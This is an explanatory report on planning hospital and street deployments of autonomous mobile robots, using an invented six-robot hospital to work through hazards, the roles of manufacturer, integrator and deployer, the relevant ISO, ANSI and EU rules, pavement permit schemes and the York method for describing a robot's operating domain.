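# Planning the deployment of autonomous mobile robots among people: site, tasks, human roles and records

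## What is a deployment plan for a mobile robot?

A deployment plan for a mobile robot is the set of documents in which an organisation decides, before the robot starts work, where it will operate, where it may not go, what it may do, who will be near it, who is responsible for it and what the organisation will record. In a hospital, the plan may be spread across a risk assessment, a floor plan, a staff rota and a supplier's contract, and much of the planning consists of making these documents consistent.

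### Mobile robots and fixed robots

The international standards body ISO (2017) defines a mobile robot as a "robot able to travel under its own control". Its general robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2021) describes a robot as a programmed mechanism with a degree of autonomy, the ability to perform intended tasks based on its current state and sensor readings without human intervention. Two features matter for planning: the machine moves itself through a space, and it chooses at least part of its path or actions while no person steers it.

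Mobile robots take many forms. Warehouse carts are motorised platforms, sometimes with a conveyor or lifting device on top. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the American standard for industrial mobile robots puts platforms with an arm and gripper in a separate class. These bring the hazards of a moving arm to wherever the platform stops. Hospital couriers are carts with lockable compartments, and pavement delivery robots carry parcels or meals along public footways. Humanoids have a body, head and limbs and move somewhat as people do. One that walks on two legs can fall over when it loses power, whereas a cart stops. The automated guided vehicle, which follows a marked path across a factory floor, is a borderline case because it makes very few decisions of its own.

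The International Federation of Robotics counted 102,900 transport and logistics robots sold in 2024, more than half of all professional service robots sold that year (*service robots see global growth boom*). Their main use was indoor transport in places closed to the public, so much of the experience with these robots comes from sites without patients or visitors.

A fixed industrial arm is simpler to deploy than a mobile robot. Engineers bolt it down, work out the volume its moving parts can sweep, and fence off that volume. They design the surroundings around the robot, so parts arrive at a set place and opening the gate stops the arm. ISO (2025) notes in a draft revision of its vocabulary that the corresponding volume for a mobile robot is everything it could in theory reach by travelling. In a hospital with automatic doors and lifts, that is most of the building. The draft lists two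 ways to limit this volume, special markers on floors and walls or software limits in the robot's internal map. Software limits are weaker than a fence because they hold the robot in only while the software works and the robot knows where it is, and they don't keep people out.

### An invented hospital

This section and later ones use an invented hospital as an example. Six delivery robots carry linen, meals and sealed medicine boxes by lift from the basement to two wards, one of them for patients with dementia. Each robot weighs 120 kg when loaded, travels at up to 1.2 m/s, takes 0.5 s to react to an obstacle and then brakes at 1 m/s².

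St. Joseph's Children's Hospital in Tampa runs something close to this. A robot nicknamed Turbo Teddy fetches medicines from a basement pharmacy. According to FOX 13's *Meet Turbo Teddy*, it makes 10 to 20 deliveries a day, opens secure doors with its own badge and rides the lift alone. Its loads include chemotherapy, which cannot go through the hospital's tube system because it must not be shaken.

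### Hazard, risk and the order of remedies

A hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health. A risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity. Both definitions come from the European Union's Machinery Regulation, and ISO (2025) uses almost identical wording in its draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety. The draft could still change, since CEN-CENELEC reports in *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* that an earlier vote on the second draft was negative.

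In the invented hospital, the hazard is a moving mass of 120 kg, both in the basement and on the dementia ward. The risk differs because a porter in the basement sees the robot coming and steps aside, while a frail patient on the ward may step into its path, and a fall may break a hip. At full speed the robot travels 0.60 m before it begins to brake (1.2 × 0.5) and another 0.72 m while braking (1.2² ÷ 2), so it needs 1.32 m to stop.

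Risk reduction follows a fixed order. Under the Regulation, a manufacturer must first eliminate hazards or, where that is impossible, minimise the risks by design. Protective measures come next, for the risks that remain. Last, the manufacturer must inform users of whatever risk is left and state whether they need training. A hospital can apply the same order to its own site:

- Remove the hazard, or shrink it. The robot stops at the door of the dementia ward and a member of staff takes the load from there. If it has to go in, it can go slowly: at 0.6 m/s the invented robot stops within 0.48 m and carries a quarter of the energy.
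- Guard against it. Scanners stop the robot when a person comes too close.
- Warn and train. Staff learn how to stop the robot, and signs tell visitors that it is about.

The order matters most where the last step is least effective. A sign works only if a person reads it, understands it and remembers it at the next corner, and many patients with dementia cannot do all three.

The risk that remains after these steps is the residual risk. In its draft, ISO distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from that after the user has added more. It considers measures built in at the design stage preferable to those the user adds, and usually more effective. The designer writes the instructions, but they reduce risk only if the user follows them.

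### Manufacturer, integrator and deployer

The manufacturer, the integrator and the deployer therefore share the work. The American R15.08 series for industrial mobile robots has one part for each, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The manufacturer designs and makes the robot for a specified operating environment, meaning conditions that it has written down. The integrator adapts the robot to one application and sets it up in a particular place. The deployer, which standards often call the "user", puts the robot to work there and has to keep the risk acceptable under current conditions, including any new beds, building works and temporary staff. A3 (2026), the trade association behind the series, says the topics of the user part include managing changes to the robot's application and to its current operating environment.

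The Robot Report summarises each party's duties. The integrator performs the risk assessment for the installed system. The manufacturer and integrator both supply the information that the deployer needs for safe use, and the deployer turns it into training and working practices. A deployer that modifies the robot takes on the role and duties of manufacturer or integrator. If the invented hospital bolted a taller cabinet onto its robots to fit more linen, it could no longer hold the supplier responsible for their stability.

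The deployer's share is harder than this division suggests, because guidance for deployers is thin and assumes a certain kind of site. According to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*, ISO standards do not address user requirements, so American and Canadian experts had to write a user part for industrial robot cells. R15.08 Part 1 is meant primarily for structured and semi-structured workplaces where the people who interact with the robots have been trained. A hospital can train its nurses and porters, but its patients and visitors will be untrained. It can therefore use the same division of labour but has to deal with untrained people by other means.

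Rental agreements also make the roles of manufacturer and integrator harder to separate. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* reports that robot makers increasingly rent robots to hospitals. NEURA Robotics, for example, leases a robot that moves empty beds for a fixed monthly fee. A firm that owns and services the machines on a ward may be both manufacturer and integrator, so the plan has to state which duties the firm holds and which stay with the hospital.

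### What a robot can do and what it may do

Suppose a supplier brings a robot to the invented hospital and it drives from the basement to the ward and back without a fault. The hospital now knows that the robot can make the trip, but has not yet decided whether to permit it. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, call confusing capability with permission a category error. In their account, capability is a property of the system, while permission is relational. It depends on the place, the people in it, the rules that apply and the oversight in force, so the same robot may be permitted to do a task at one site but not at another.

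Eide and Holt's best example is a care-home resident who says to a robot, "Give me my insulin." The robot may well be able to hand it over, but they want it to refuse without distressing the resident, alert the nursing staff and document the exchange, because it is not authorised to give medicines.

*ARC* is a preprint without peer review from a company, Wybe Labs, that is proposing its own certification and authorisation schemes based on this distinction. The distinction is sound without those schemes, but Eide and Holt are wrong to treat capability as the same at every site. A robot that steers well between warehouse racks may miss a glass door or the thin legs of a drip stand. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) is more careful, and limits a deployment claim to one bounded combination of system version, task, robot body, environment, authority and evidence. It considers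 a label such as "indoor operation" too broad because it omits variables that affect capability as well as risk. Even a different payload can put the robot outside the conditions its tests support. A new site therefore raises the questions of whether the robot still works there and whether the deployer should let it operate.

A demonstration answers neither question very well. The supplier picks the hour, the route and the load, so the audience sees that the trip is possible but not what happens when the lift is out of order or a patient takes hold of the robot and will not let go. A product certificate is firmer evidence, but it covers the product under the conditions its manufacturer stated, and whoever issued it has probably never seen the ward.

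A long service record is good evidence of what a robot can do, but weaker evidence that it should be permitted at a site. Eide and Holt cite Diligent Robotics, which reports that its Moxi robot has made more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries. That record would be more useful for deciding whether to permit a robot if it came with counts of injuries and near misses and a description of the wards. In its ISO 12100 draft, ISO cautions against presuming a low risk because there have been few or no accidents. Experience also transfers unevenly between kinds of place. *Fostering Robots* (2025) accepts findings from pavement delivery robots as a partial guide to controlling a robot's speed and making its movements readable in a home, but not as a guide to privacy or family life there.

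Care robots are further from sustained deployment than courier robots. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of care technology, found no robot that had reached sustained deployment. The three that came closest acted within narrow limits, under human supervision or explicit governance.

The Machinery Regulation requires control systems that keep a machine whose behaviour can evolve by itself within its "defined task and movement space", so someone must first define that task and space. For a particular ward, only the hospital and its integrator know enough to do this in detail, and they must do it again for each extension. The Tampa robot, for example, will soon also serve two paediatric intensive care units and an infusion centre, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Autonomous robot dog delivers medications to children at St. Joseph's Children's Hospital*.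 The same robot will then work with different patients, corridors and staff receiving the medicines.

### What the plan contains

A plan has seven parts. The right-hand column fills them in for the invented hospital.

| Part | What it settles | Invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Routes, doors, lifts, and the conditions under which the robot may run | Basement corridor, lift, two wards |
| People | Who will be near the robot, and what they know about it | Porters, nurses, visitors, patients with dementia |
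| Tasks | What the robot may do, for whom and at what hours | Carrying linen, meals and sealed medicine boxes |
| No-go areas | Where the robot may never enter | Patients' rooms |
| Human roles | Who watches the robot, who can stop it, who receives its load, who answers for it | A supervisor on each shift; a named nurse on each ward to receive medicines |
| Records | What the robot and the staff store, and for how long | Robot, box, route, time, and the person who opened the compartment |
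| Decision to start | Who gives the go-ahead, and on what evidence | A named manager, after checks on site |

Practitioners arrive at similar lists. When Moscow hospitals introduced delivery robots, the project team set the routes and the loading and hand-over points, trained the staff and arranged standing technical support, the project's head, Sergei Runov, told the city news agency Агентство «Москва» (*Роботы-доставщики помогают московским врачам уделять больше времени пациентам*, roughly "Delivery robots help Moscow doctors spend more time with patients"). Runov speaks for the project, so his account is favourable, but his team was still reworking the robot's control system, the log-in and the information on delivery status during the pilot. Two of these concern the hand-over of loads between people and the robot. Researchers who take robots into public places plan in much the same way.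 *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) recommends doing as much laboratory testing as possible before the robot reaches the site, and preparing data protection and data storage plans before anyone meets it.

The parts of a deployment plan depend on each other, and a gap in one can undo another that looks complete. In the invented hospital, a robot leaves the pharmacy at two in the morning with a sealed box of medicine for the dementia ward. The task is on the approved list, the route is clear and the robot arrives on time. The only nurse on duty is helping a patient in the bathroom. The plan names a nurse to receive medicines during the day but nobody at night, so the box waits in the corridor, where patients can reach it and may mistake it for their own. This gap in staffing makes the task unacceptable at that hour, and the hospital must either name a night receiver or stop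 night runs to that ward.

Suppose a night nurse is assigned to receive the robot's medicine deliveries, but the whole ward shares one code for the compartment. If a vial is later found missing, the log shows only that somebody entered the code at 02:14. That could have been the nurse, a colleague, or a visitor who watched her type it. A medicine delivery is acceptable only if a named nurse is able to accept it and the log shows who received it.

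No-go areas can cause the same kind of trouble, and a planner who looks only at the map would miss it. Barring the robots from the dementia ward prevents collisions there, but it also moves the hand-over to the ward door, so a nurse who works alone must leave her patients to collect each box.

### Why the plan comes first

Changes are more expensive once the robots are running. A route involves lift controls, door permissions, space for the robots to wait and staff who know where to expect them, so a new route means redoing some of that while the wards depend on the deliveries. Staffing takes even longer to change. If nobody on the night shift is free to receive medicines, the hospital has to change the rota or add staff, and it would do better to learn what that costs before it signs the contract.

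The hospital can change routes and staffing later, but it cannot recover data that were never recorded, and a robot stores only what someone has configured it to store. For self-evolving machines whose safety functions run on software, the Machinery Regulation requires a control system that can record data on safety-related decisions, with each record kept for one year. These data serve only to show an authority, on request, that the machine conforms to the Regulation. They need not include who took a medicine box, how long the robot stood in the corridor or whether the supervisor answered an alarm. If the hospital wants this information after an accident, it has to request it while the integrator is still setting up the log.

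## Who must make the plan, and under which rules?

Workplace law places the duty to plan mainly on the deployer. Most robot-specific rules apply to the manufacturer and the integrator. In the invented hospital, the supplier must deliver a robot and instructions that meet the product rules. The hospital, as an employer, must decide whether and how the robot may run on its wards.

A standard is a technical text that committees of experts agree on, and following it is voluntary unless something else makes it binding. A hospital can write it into the purchase contract, or an insurer can insist on it. EU law also gives manufacturers an incentive to follow "harmonised" standards, which the European Commission has listed for this purpose, because authorities then presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, told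 ZDNet Korea that standards are not law, but that firms have to comply once customers or regulators ask for certification.

In the table, "voluntary" means that no law imposes the text directly.

| Instrument | Written for | Force | Places and people | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 Part 1 | Manufacturer | Voluntary, US | Industrial workplaces, trained people | Published 2020, reaffirmed 2026 |
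| R15.08 Part 2 | Integrator | Voluntary, US | The same, including fleets | Published July 2023 |
| R15.08 Part 3 | Deployer | Voluntary, US | The same, in daily use | Published April 2026 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Manufacturer, with an annex on preparing the site | Voluntary | Driverless trucks, without the added hazards of public zones | 2023 edition, due for revision |
| ISO 10218 Parts 1 and 2 | Manufacturer and integrator of robot arms | Voluntary | Industrial sites without the public | Published 2025 |
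| ISO 13482 | Manufacturer and supplier | Voluntary | Service robots outside industry and medicine | 2014 edition; successor a final draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Manufacturer of robots that must balance | None yet | Workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft in mid-2026; publication planned for 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer, importer, distributor | Law | Machines sold in the EU, wherever they work | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
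| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer of AI systems | Law | AI used in the EU; most duties do not reach machinery directly | Amended July 2026 |
| US Occupational Safety and Health Act | Employer | Law | Employees | In force |
| UK Health and Safety at Work Act | Employer | Law | Employees and others whom the work affects | In force |
| Pavement rules, such as Japan's notification scheme | Operator | Law, where adopted | Public footways | Vary by country and city |

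### Standards for industrial sites

According to ANSI, "industrial" in the R15.08 series covers laboratories, pharmaceutical sites and logistics, as well as "other workplaces not traditionally considered strictly" industrial. A hospital basement with porters and linen cages could reasonably count. Part 2 also covers fleets, meaning several robots working as one system. ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2023), the catalogue entry for Part 2, describes the simplest type of machine in the series as a mobile robot without attachments, which fits the hospital's carts.

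Part 3, on use, is 77 pages long and costs $165 from A3. It guides the deployer on risk assessment and on keeping personnel safe throughout the life of the equipment. It has no official standing outside the United States, but a European or Asian hospital can use it as a checklist, since ISO has no equivalent for users. ISO has begun an international standard for industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1. Its catalogue entry, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, lists the standard as a working draft and defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts public access.

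ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023), covers driverless industrial trucks, which are powered trucks designed to carry loads automatically. Its examples include the autonomous mobile robot and the older automated guided vehicle. It is a type-C standard, meaning one written for a single class of machine. For machines built to it, it takes precedence where it differs from a general standard such as ISO 12100. Its entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue has carried the stage code 90.92 since December 2023. ISO uses that code for a standard it intends to revise, so a contract should name the edition.

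A robot arm comes under ISO 10218. ANSI gives 29 October 2025 as the publication date of the American adoption, R15.06. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part of the standard, excludes hazards that arise from mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. It also excludes healthcare of a person and hazards that arise when the public has access. If the hospital later wanted a cart with an arm to put boxes on a shelf, the integrator would need one standard for the arm and another for the base, and would have to assess the hazards of the combination, such as the cart tipping when the arm extends with a load.

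Robots that need power to stay upright have no finished standard. BSI, the British standards body, explains in a notice on the proposed work that ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 omits the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not address the industrial environment. ISO 25785-1 should fill part of that gap. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it, with publication planned for about May 2028. According to ISO's catalogue entry, *Robotics*, the draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover humanoids on hospital wards. The entry refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other places.

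### The standard for service robots

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for robots that serve people outside industry, and the 2014 edition is due for replacement. In mid-2026, ISO's *Robotics*, the catalogue entry for ISO 13482, still listed the new edition as a final draft in the approval phase. ISO registered that draft on 24 July 2025, according to the iTeh catalogue's copy of *Robotics*. A hospital signing a contract now should check the catalogue again and specify which edition the robot has to meet.

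The change matters for a hospital with lifts, because ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft that went out for comment, adds a clause on robots working with lifts and an annex with an example of how to evaluate the safety of robots that board them. It also adds requirements on cyber security and data protection, and has a separate heading on people's awareness of the robot. The final text may differ, but the draft is still a useful source of questions for a supplier whose product predates it, for example whether anyone has tested what the robot does when the lift doors close on it.

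The same draft sets safety requirements for the manufacturer and the supplier. It gives some guidance on integration and use, but no part of it is a user standard like R15.08 Part 3. A hospital that buys a robot made to ISO 13482 therefore still has to write its own working procedures.

### Which standard fits the hospital robots?

The six invented robots resemble driverless trucks because they carry loads, drive automatically and have no arm. ISO 3691-4 and R15.08 both fit reasonably well in the basement, where the hospital can train the porters and keep visitors out.

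ISO 3691-4 is a poor fit for the wards because it does not apply to the additional hazards of trucks intended for public zones, for which it refers to ISO 13482. ISO defines a public zone as a space open to all persons "without specific training, instruction or awareness", so a ward can be a public zone even if it is inside a private building. The locked door on the dementia ward does not change that, since the patients and visitors behind it are still untrained.

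However, the draft new edition of ISO 13482 excludes driverless trucks that ISO 3691-4 covers. If both exclusions apply in full, neither standard covers the ward robots.

It is reasonable to apply both standards to the robot. ISO 3691-4 excludes the additional hazards of a public zone but not the truck itself, so its requirements on braking and stability can still apply. ISO 13482 covers the hazards that the ward adds, such as collisions with untrained people. The draft of ISO 13482 supports this reading because it applies to robots with several intended uses if one of those uses falls within its scope, as with a robot that serves both the basement and the wards. This is an interpretation, and a test house might disagree. The hospital should ask the manufacturer to state in writing which clauses of which standard the robot meets, and for which parts of the route.

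ISO 3691-4 also does not cover the additional hazards that can occur during operation with specific hygienic requirements. This hospital's robots carry both meals and linen, so the infection-control team will have to decide whether one robot may carry soiled linen and then meals on the same day. ISO 13482 excludes robots that are medical devices. A cart that moves a sealed box is probably not legally a medical device, since it does not diagnose or treat anyone. If a software update let it choose a dose or measure a patient's temperature, the hospital would have to reassess this.

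A robot that meets the right standard may still rely on figures that don't suit the people around it. The draft of ISO 13482 refers to ISO 13855, which bases the position of safety sensors on how fast parts of the human body approach. In a footnote, ISO tells anyone using that standard to consider whether its numbers suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". The hospital should therefore ask which approach speeds the supplier assumed and whether it has tested the robot with people who use walking frames.

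R15.08 is still useful for staff procedures on the wards, but the hospital should not use it to claim that patients are safe, because it is written for trained people.

### Product law in the European Union

The Machinery Regulation becomes binding on 20 January 2027. Until then manufacturers follow the 2006 Machinery Directive, so two robots of the same model, one sold in December 2026 and the other in February 2027, can fall under different laws. The Regulation's duties fall on manufacturers, importers and distributors, and can also fall on a hospital that substantially modifies a robot. Moving a robot to a new ward within the manufacturer's limits isn't normally a substantial modification, but the hospital must still reassess the risk.

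The EU AI Act places duties on deployers as well as on providers, the firms that develop AI systems or place them on the market. Article 26 requires a deployer of a high-risk AI system to follow its instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, keep logs and tell workers before using the system at their workplace. Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent safety assessment. A camera system that uses machine learning to recognise people and stop the robot could meet that test, but an ordinary laser scanner that stops the robot whenever something enters a fixed zone would not.

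In July 2026 the EU changed this for machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, the amendment entered into force on 27 July and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, its list of product laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 26 is not among them in the new wording marked in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

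The requirements for manufacturers are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add to it the technical requirements for high-risk AI, along with duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The amendment's preamble says these should apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission is not required to add Article 26, which sets out the special duties of deployers. Unless it does so anyway, the hospital will have to rely on the robot's instructions and on employment law.

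Industry and labour see the change differently. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of double assessment and estimated the saving for a typical small or medium-sized firm at up to €600,000 in the first year. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece in Social Europe, warns that until August 2028 no binding AI rules would cover, for example, a forklift's collision-avoidance system.

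The warning is partly right, but machinery's move out of Section A did not cause the delay. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the same date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI in products that stayed in Section A, so machinery would have waited until then anyway. The piece that gives the warning also goes too far in claiming that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, since the Regulation already has rules for machines whose behaviour can evolve. The lasting loss is on the deployer's side, and the piece's call for accountability among those who deploy the technology, as well as those who design it, is a fair response to that loss.

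Parts of the AI Act can still apply to the hospital. Medical devices stayed in Section A, to the regret of DIGITALEUROPE, so a robot that counts as a medical device and contains high-risk AI could make the hospital subject to Article 26 from August 2028. Duties for a separate list of sensitive uses, including employment, start on 2 December 2027. If the fleet software timed how quickly each nurse collected a box and a manager used the scores to evaluate staff, that function could be high-risk under the employment heading, whatever the rules for the cart. The general duty to promote AI literacy among staff also remains for systems outside the high-risk category, although Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, calls the new version less stringent and closer to a duty to make an effort than to achieve a result.

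### The employer's duties

Employment law applies directly to the deployer, regardless of how intelligent the robot is. The US and the UK differ mostly in whom that law protects.

In the United States, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires an employer to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause its employees death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, has no standard specifically for robots. To show that a hazard is "recognised", an inspector can cite a consensus standard such as R15.08, which can give a voluntary standard legal weight. The clause protects employees, so in a hospital it covers a porter injured by a robot but not an injured patient. Patients rely mainly on negligence and product liability claims, which usually start after an injury.

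In the United Kingdom, section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 protects an employer's own staff, and section 3 protects other people whom its work may put at risk, so far as is reasonably practicable. The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require a suitable and sufficient risk assessment covering both groups, and an employer with five or more staff must record its significant findings. Separate rules on work equipment require the employer to choose equipment that suits the place where people will use it. For a British hospital, these duties cover much of a deployment plan. The hospital has to know who is on the ward, assess how the robot could harm them, write down the result and revise it when conditions change.

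EU employers have a comparable duty to assess risks to workers under the 1989 Framework Directive and the national laws that implement it. This duty does not fully replace Article 26 because it focuses on workers rather than everyone who encounters a robot.

### Streets and pavements

The rules change again when a robot leaves the building. No single deployer controls who is on a public footway, so some governments require the operator to notify them or get a permit before using a robot there.

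Japan uses notification. Since April 2023 its Road Traffic Act has had a category for small remotely operated vehicles, and the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The operator checks that the robot qualifies. It may be at most 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, travel no faster than 6 km/h and must have an emergency stop device.
2. At least a week before starting, the operator notifies the public safety commission of the prefecture, the body that oversees the local police. The notice states where the robot will travel, where the remote operator will work and how to reach that person, and where the emergency stop device is.
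3. The commission issues a number, which the operator displays on the robot.
4. On the street, the robot follows rules much like those for pedestrians and gives way to them. The police can stop or move it if it creates a danger.

The operator therefore has to settle several parts of a deployment plan before the first trip, but notification leaves most of the judgement about the route to them.

San Francisco chose a stricter permit in December 2017. A firm had to carry insurance and apply to the city's Public Works department, describing its device and the area where it wanted to test. The permit allowed only testing, and only in certain industrial districts. Each firm could run three robots, and the city capped the total at nine. The robots could travel at no more than 3 mph, with a human operator within 30 feet. If the invented hospital wanted to send a robot across the road to an annex,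 its speed of 1.2 m/s (about 4.3 km/h, or 2.7 mph) would meet the limits in both schemes. But the San Francisco conditions would have required a person to walk with the robot, which removes most of the reason to use one for the delivery.

Los Angeles has since written detailed rules for delivery robots, including speed and weight limits, accessible signage and data sharing. Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews describe them in *Make Room for Robots* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). Losing public support can stop a pilot from expanding. In Chicago, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the programme by mid-April 2026, and over a quarter of them had also reported incidents, including collisions, injuries and obstructed wheelchairs. The reports come from people who oppose the robots and don't include a count of trips, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from them. Even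 so, they helped lead an alderman in one of the 14 pilot neighbourhoods to block further expansion in February. Other cities, such as Toronto, have banned delivery robots from pavements and bike lanes.

An international standard for pavement robots, the ISO 4448 series, is also in draft. It covers behaviour towards pedestrians, communication and incident reporting. It has no legal force in the United States, but Moe and Andrews suggest that cities refer to it in their permit conditions.

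### Do hospitals need special rules for robots?

Moe and Andrews argue that existing rules may be enough for robots in private interiors, where product safety rules and liability law already cover the machine. When building owners automated heating, ventilation and lighting in the 1970s and 1980s, existing building codes, workplace inspection and insurance covered the new systems. Automated systems now serve more than 40% of commercial floor space in the United States, without needing a new body of law.

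The analogy with boilers and ventilation systems works for the chain of responsibility. If a robot injures a porter, there is already an employer, a manufacturer and an insurer, and courts know how to deal with them. The analogy works less well for the hazard, because a robot moves around near patients while a ventilation system stays in place. An inspector can learn most of what matters about a boiler from a yearly visit, but the risk from a delivery robot depends on who is in the corridor at the time.

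MassRobotics, a robotics innovation centre in Boston, held further proposals to be needed after a workshop in September 2025. It worked on them with the standards body ASTM International, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Urban Robotics Foundation. Participants called for robots to be registered and identifiable, for standardised incident reports backed by limited "black box" data, and for operating rules that vary with place, time and crowding. They also held that robots must adapt to bystanders, who never agreed to encounter them. *Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (The Robot Report, 2026) presents the resulting report as a study of why governance may be a bigger barrier than technology. The final report is still to follow, and the published summary gives no accident figures to show how much harm the proposals would prevent.

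The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Moe and Andrews also want cities to keep a public registry of authorised robots and to require incident reports in permits and contracts. For a hospital, they differ in how they classify the building. Moe and Andrews mention surgical robots in hospitals as an example of private space, while MassRobotics lists hospitals among the places where robots already face the public. By Moe and Andrews's definition, a ward at visiting time is closer to "semipublic" space, a place such as a mall that is open to people on conditions an institution sets. Their argument therefore holds better in the basement, which is private in the ordinary sense, than on the ward.

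Moe and Andrews give other examples of why old rules alone are not enough. Hospital delivery robots often share a Wi-Fi network with the patient record system, and in 2016 an attack on the building controllers of two Finnish apartment blocks cut off the heating for about a week. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped nearly 1,600 times, and 64 of the taxis had to be retrieved manually. The cars were treating dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as the rules require, but so many requested remote help at once that the people providing it could not keep up. If the invented hospital's network failed, six robots might each stop correctly and together block the corridor that a resuscitation team needs. A rule that applies to one robot at a time would not cover this, so the hospital has to plan for the whole fleet.

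Some of the MassRobotics proposals are more useful indoors than others. A hospital would learn little from registration with a public authority, since it already knows which robots it runs, though a name and telephone number on each machine would help a visitor who finds one stuck. Incident reporting is much more useful. A hospital with six robots may see a serious near miss only once in several years, while the supplier hears of them from every site it serves. The employment laws described above create no general duty to share near misses between hospitals, so the hospital has to ask for this information when it buys the robots. The contract can require the supplier to report injuries and near misses with the same model elsewhere, and to say how many trips the figures cover.

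## How is the site described?

The Machinery Regulation requires a defined "movement space", and R15.08 relies on stated operating environments, so someone has to write down what the place is like. The University of York publishes a free method for doing this, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). Its eight stages build up a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given place. In stage 1, engineers describe where and how the robot will operate. In stage 7, they decide what it does when it ends up outside those conditions.

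The method is meant for safety engineers, developers and assessors. It covers one autonomous system at a time, and only the work done before that system enters service. A hospital that uses it for six robots also has to add the effects of running them together and keep the description correct after they enter service.

### From capabilities to an argument

Stage 1 has four activities.

1. Define the autonomous capabilities, meaning what the robot does without a person. One of the York examples is a robot that delivers small packages around an office but cannot load or unload them, so its developers rely on a person for safe loading. The invented hospital robots drive, call the lift and avoid obstacles. Staff load them, open the compartments and move any bed that blocks the way.
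2. Define and validate the operating domain, which the York team calls the operational domain model. It sets the limits within which the developers can show that the robot is acceptably safe while it uses those capabilities. It has to include things the robot will meet but has no business with, such as a dropped meal tray. Someone then checks that the scope and the level of detail are right, and records the result.
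3. Define and validate the operating scenarios. A scene is a snapshot, for example a corridor with its furniture, its lighting, a robot and a member of staff. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, such as the robot and the member of staff approaching the same blind corner from opposite sides. People with different kinds of experience review the list. Simulations help them to picture the same events, and records from robots already in service show whether anything is missing.
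4. Argue that the description is sufficient. The main claim is that it defines the scope of safe operation completely and correctly. Three narrower claims support it: that every element of the place that could affect safety is in the model, that each has enough detail, and that the list contains all the relevant scenarios. The reports from the two validation steps are the evidence.

The activities affect one another. If the robots cannot open the ward's manual doors, the hospital must either fit powered doors or leave that ward out of the operating domain, and that choice changes the scenarios. The fourth activity is the easiest to skip, but a hospital can do it by recording, in a page or two, who walked the route, at what hours, what they found and why they think nothing important is missing.

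### How much detail?

Each door's entry in an operating domain has to include what the door is made of. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may fail to detect a door made of translucent material. Similarly, the model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area should list children and adults separately instead of grouping them as "people".

Too much detail also causes trouble, because there are soon too many combinations to analyse each one by hand. Seven corridor features with four possible values each give 16,384 combinations, and an eighth such feature brings the total to 65,536.

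Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, propose starting with a coarse model and adding detail only when a safety analysis calls for it. They applied this to delivery robots for a university office building. The first version listed little more than rooms, corridors, stairs, a lift, walls, floors and doors. The analysis then identified objects that might be hard to detect, and the team tested the chosen sensors on three of them under light of varying brightness, angle and colour temperature: a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container. No single sensor detected all three objects under all conditions, so the team added the type of furniture and the lighting to the model.

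This is a sensible way to control the detail, but Osborne and Hawkins acknowledge that they have tried it on only one application. It also depends on an analyst who knows what the sensors detect poorly. The office team chose and tested its own sensors, whereas a hospital buys a finished robot and usually won't know, so it should ask the supplier for a list of materials and objects that the robot detects poorly and then look for them along the route.

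### The operating domain and self-driving cars

The car industry uses the term operational design domain for the conditions under which an automated driving system is meant to work, such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. Hawkins and colleagues treat this as another name for the operating domain. Osborne and Hawkins prefer to keep the two terms separate, partly because they found six different definitions of operational design domain. Some writers also include limits on the vehicle's behaviour in it, but Osborne and Hawkins would place those limits among the safety requirements.

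Recording facts about the site separately from requirements on the robot is useful in a hospital. For example, the gradient of a ramp is a fact about the site, and the maximum speed on that ramp is a requirement on the robot. If builders replace the ramp, the hospital updates the gradient and then checks whether the speed limit is still right. A single entry that read "ramp, slow" would leave out the reason for the limit.

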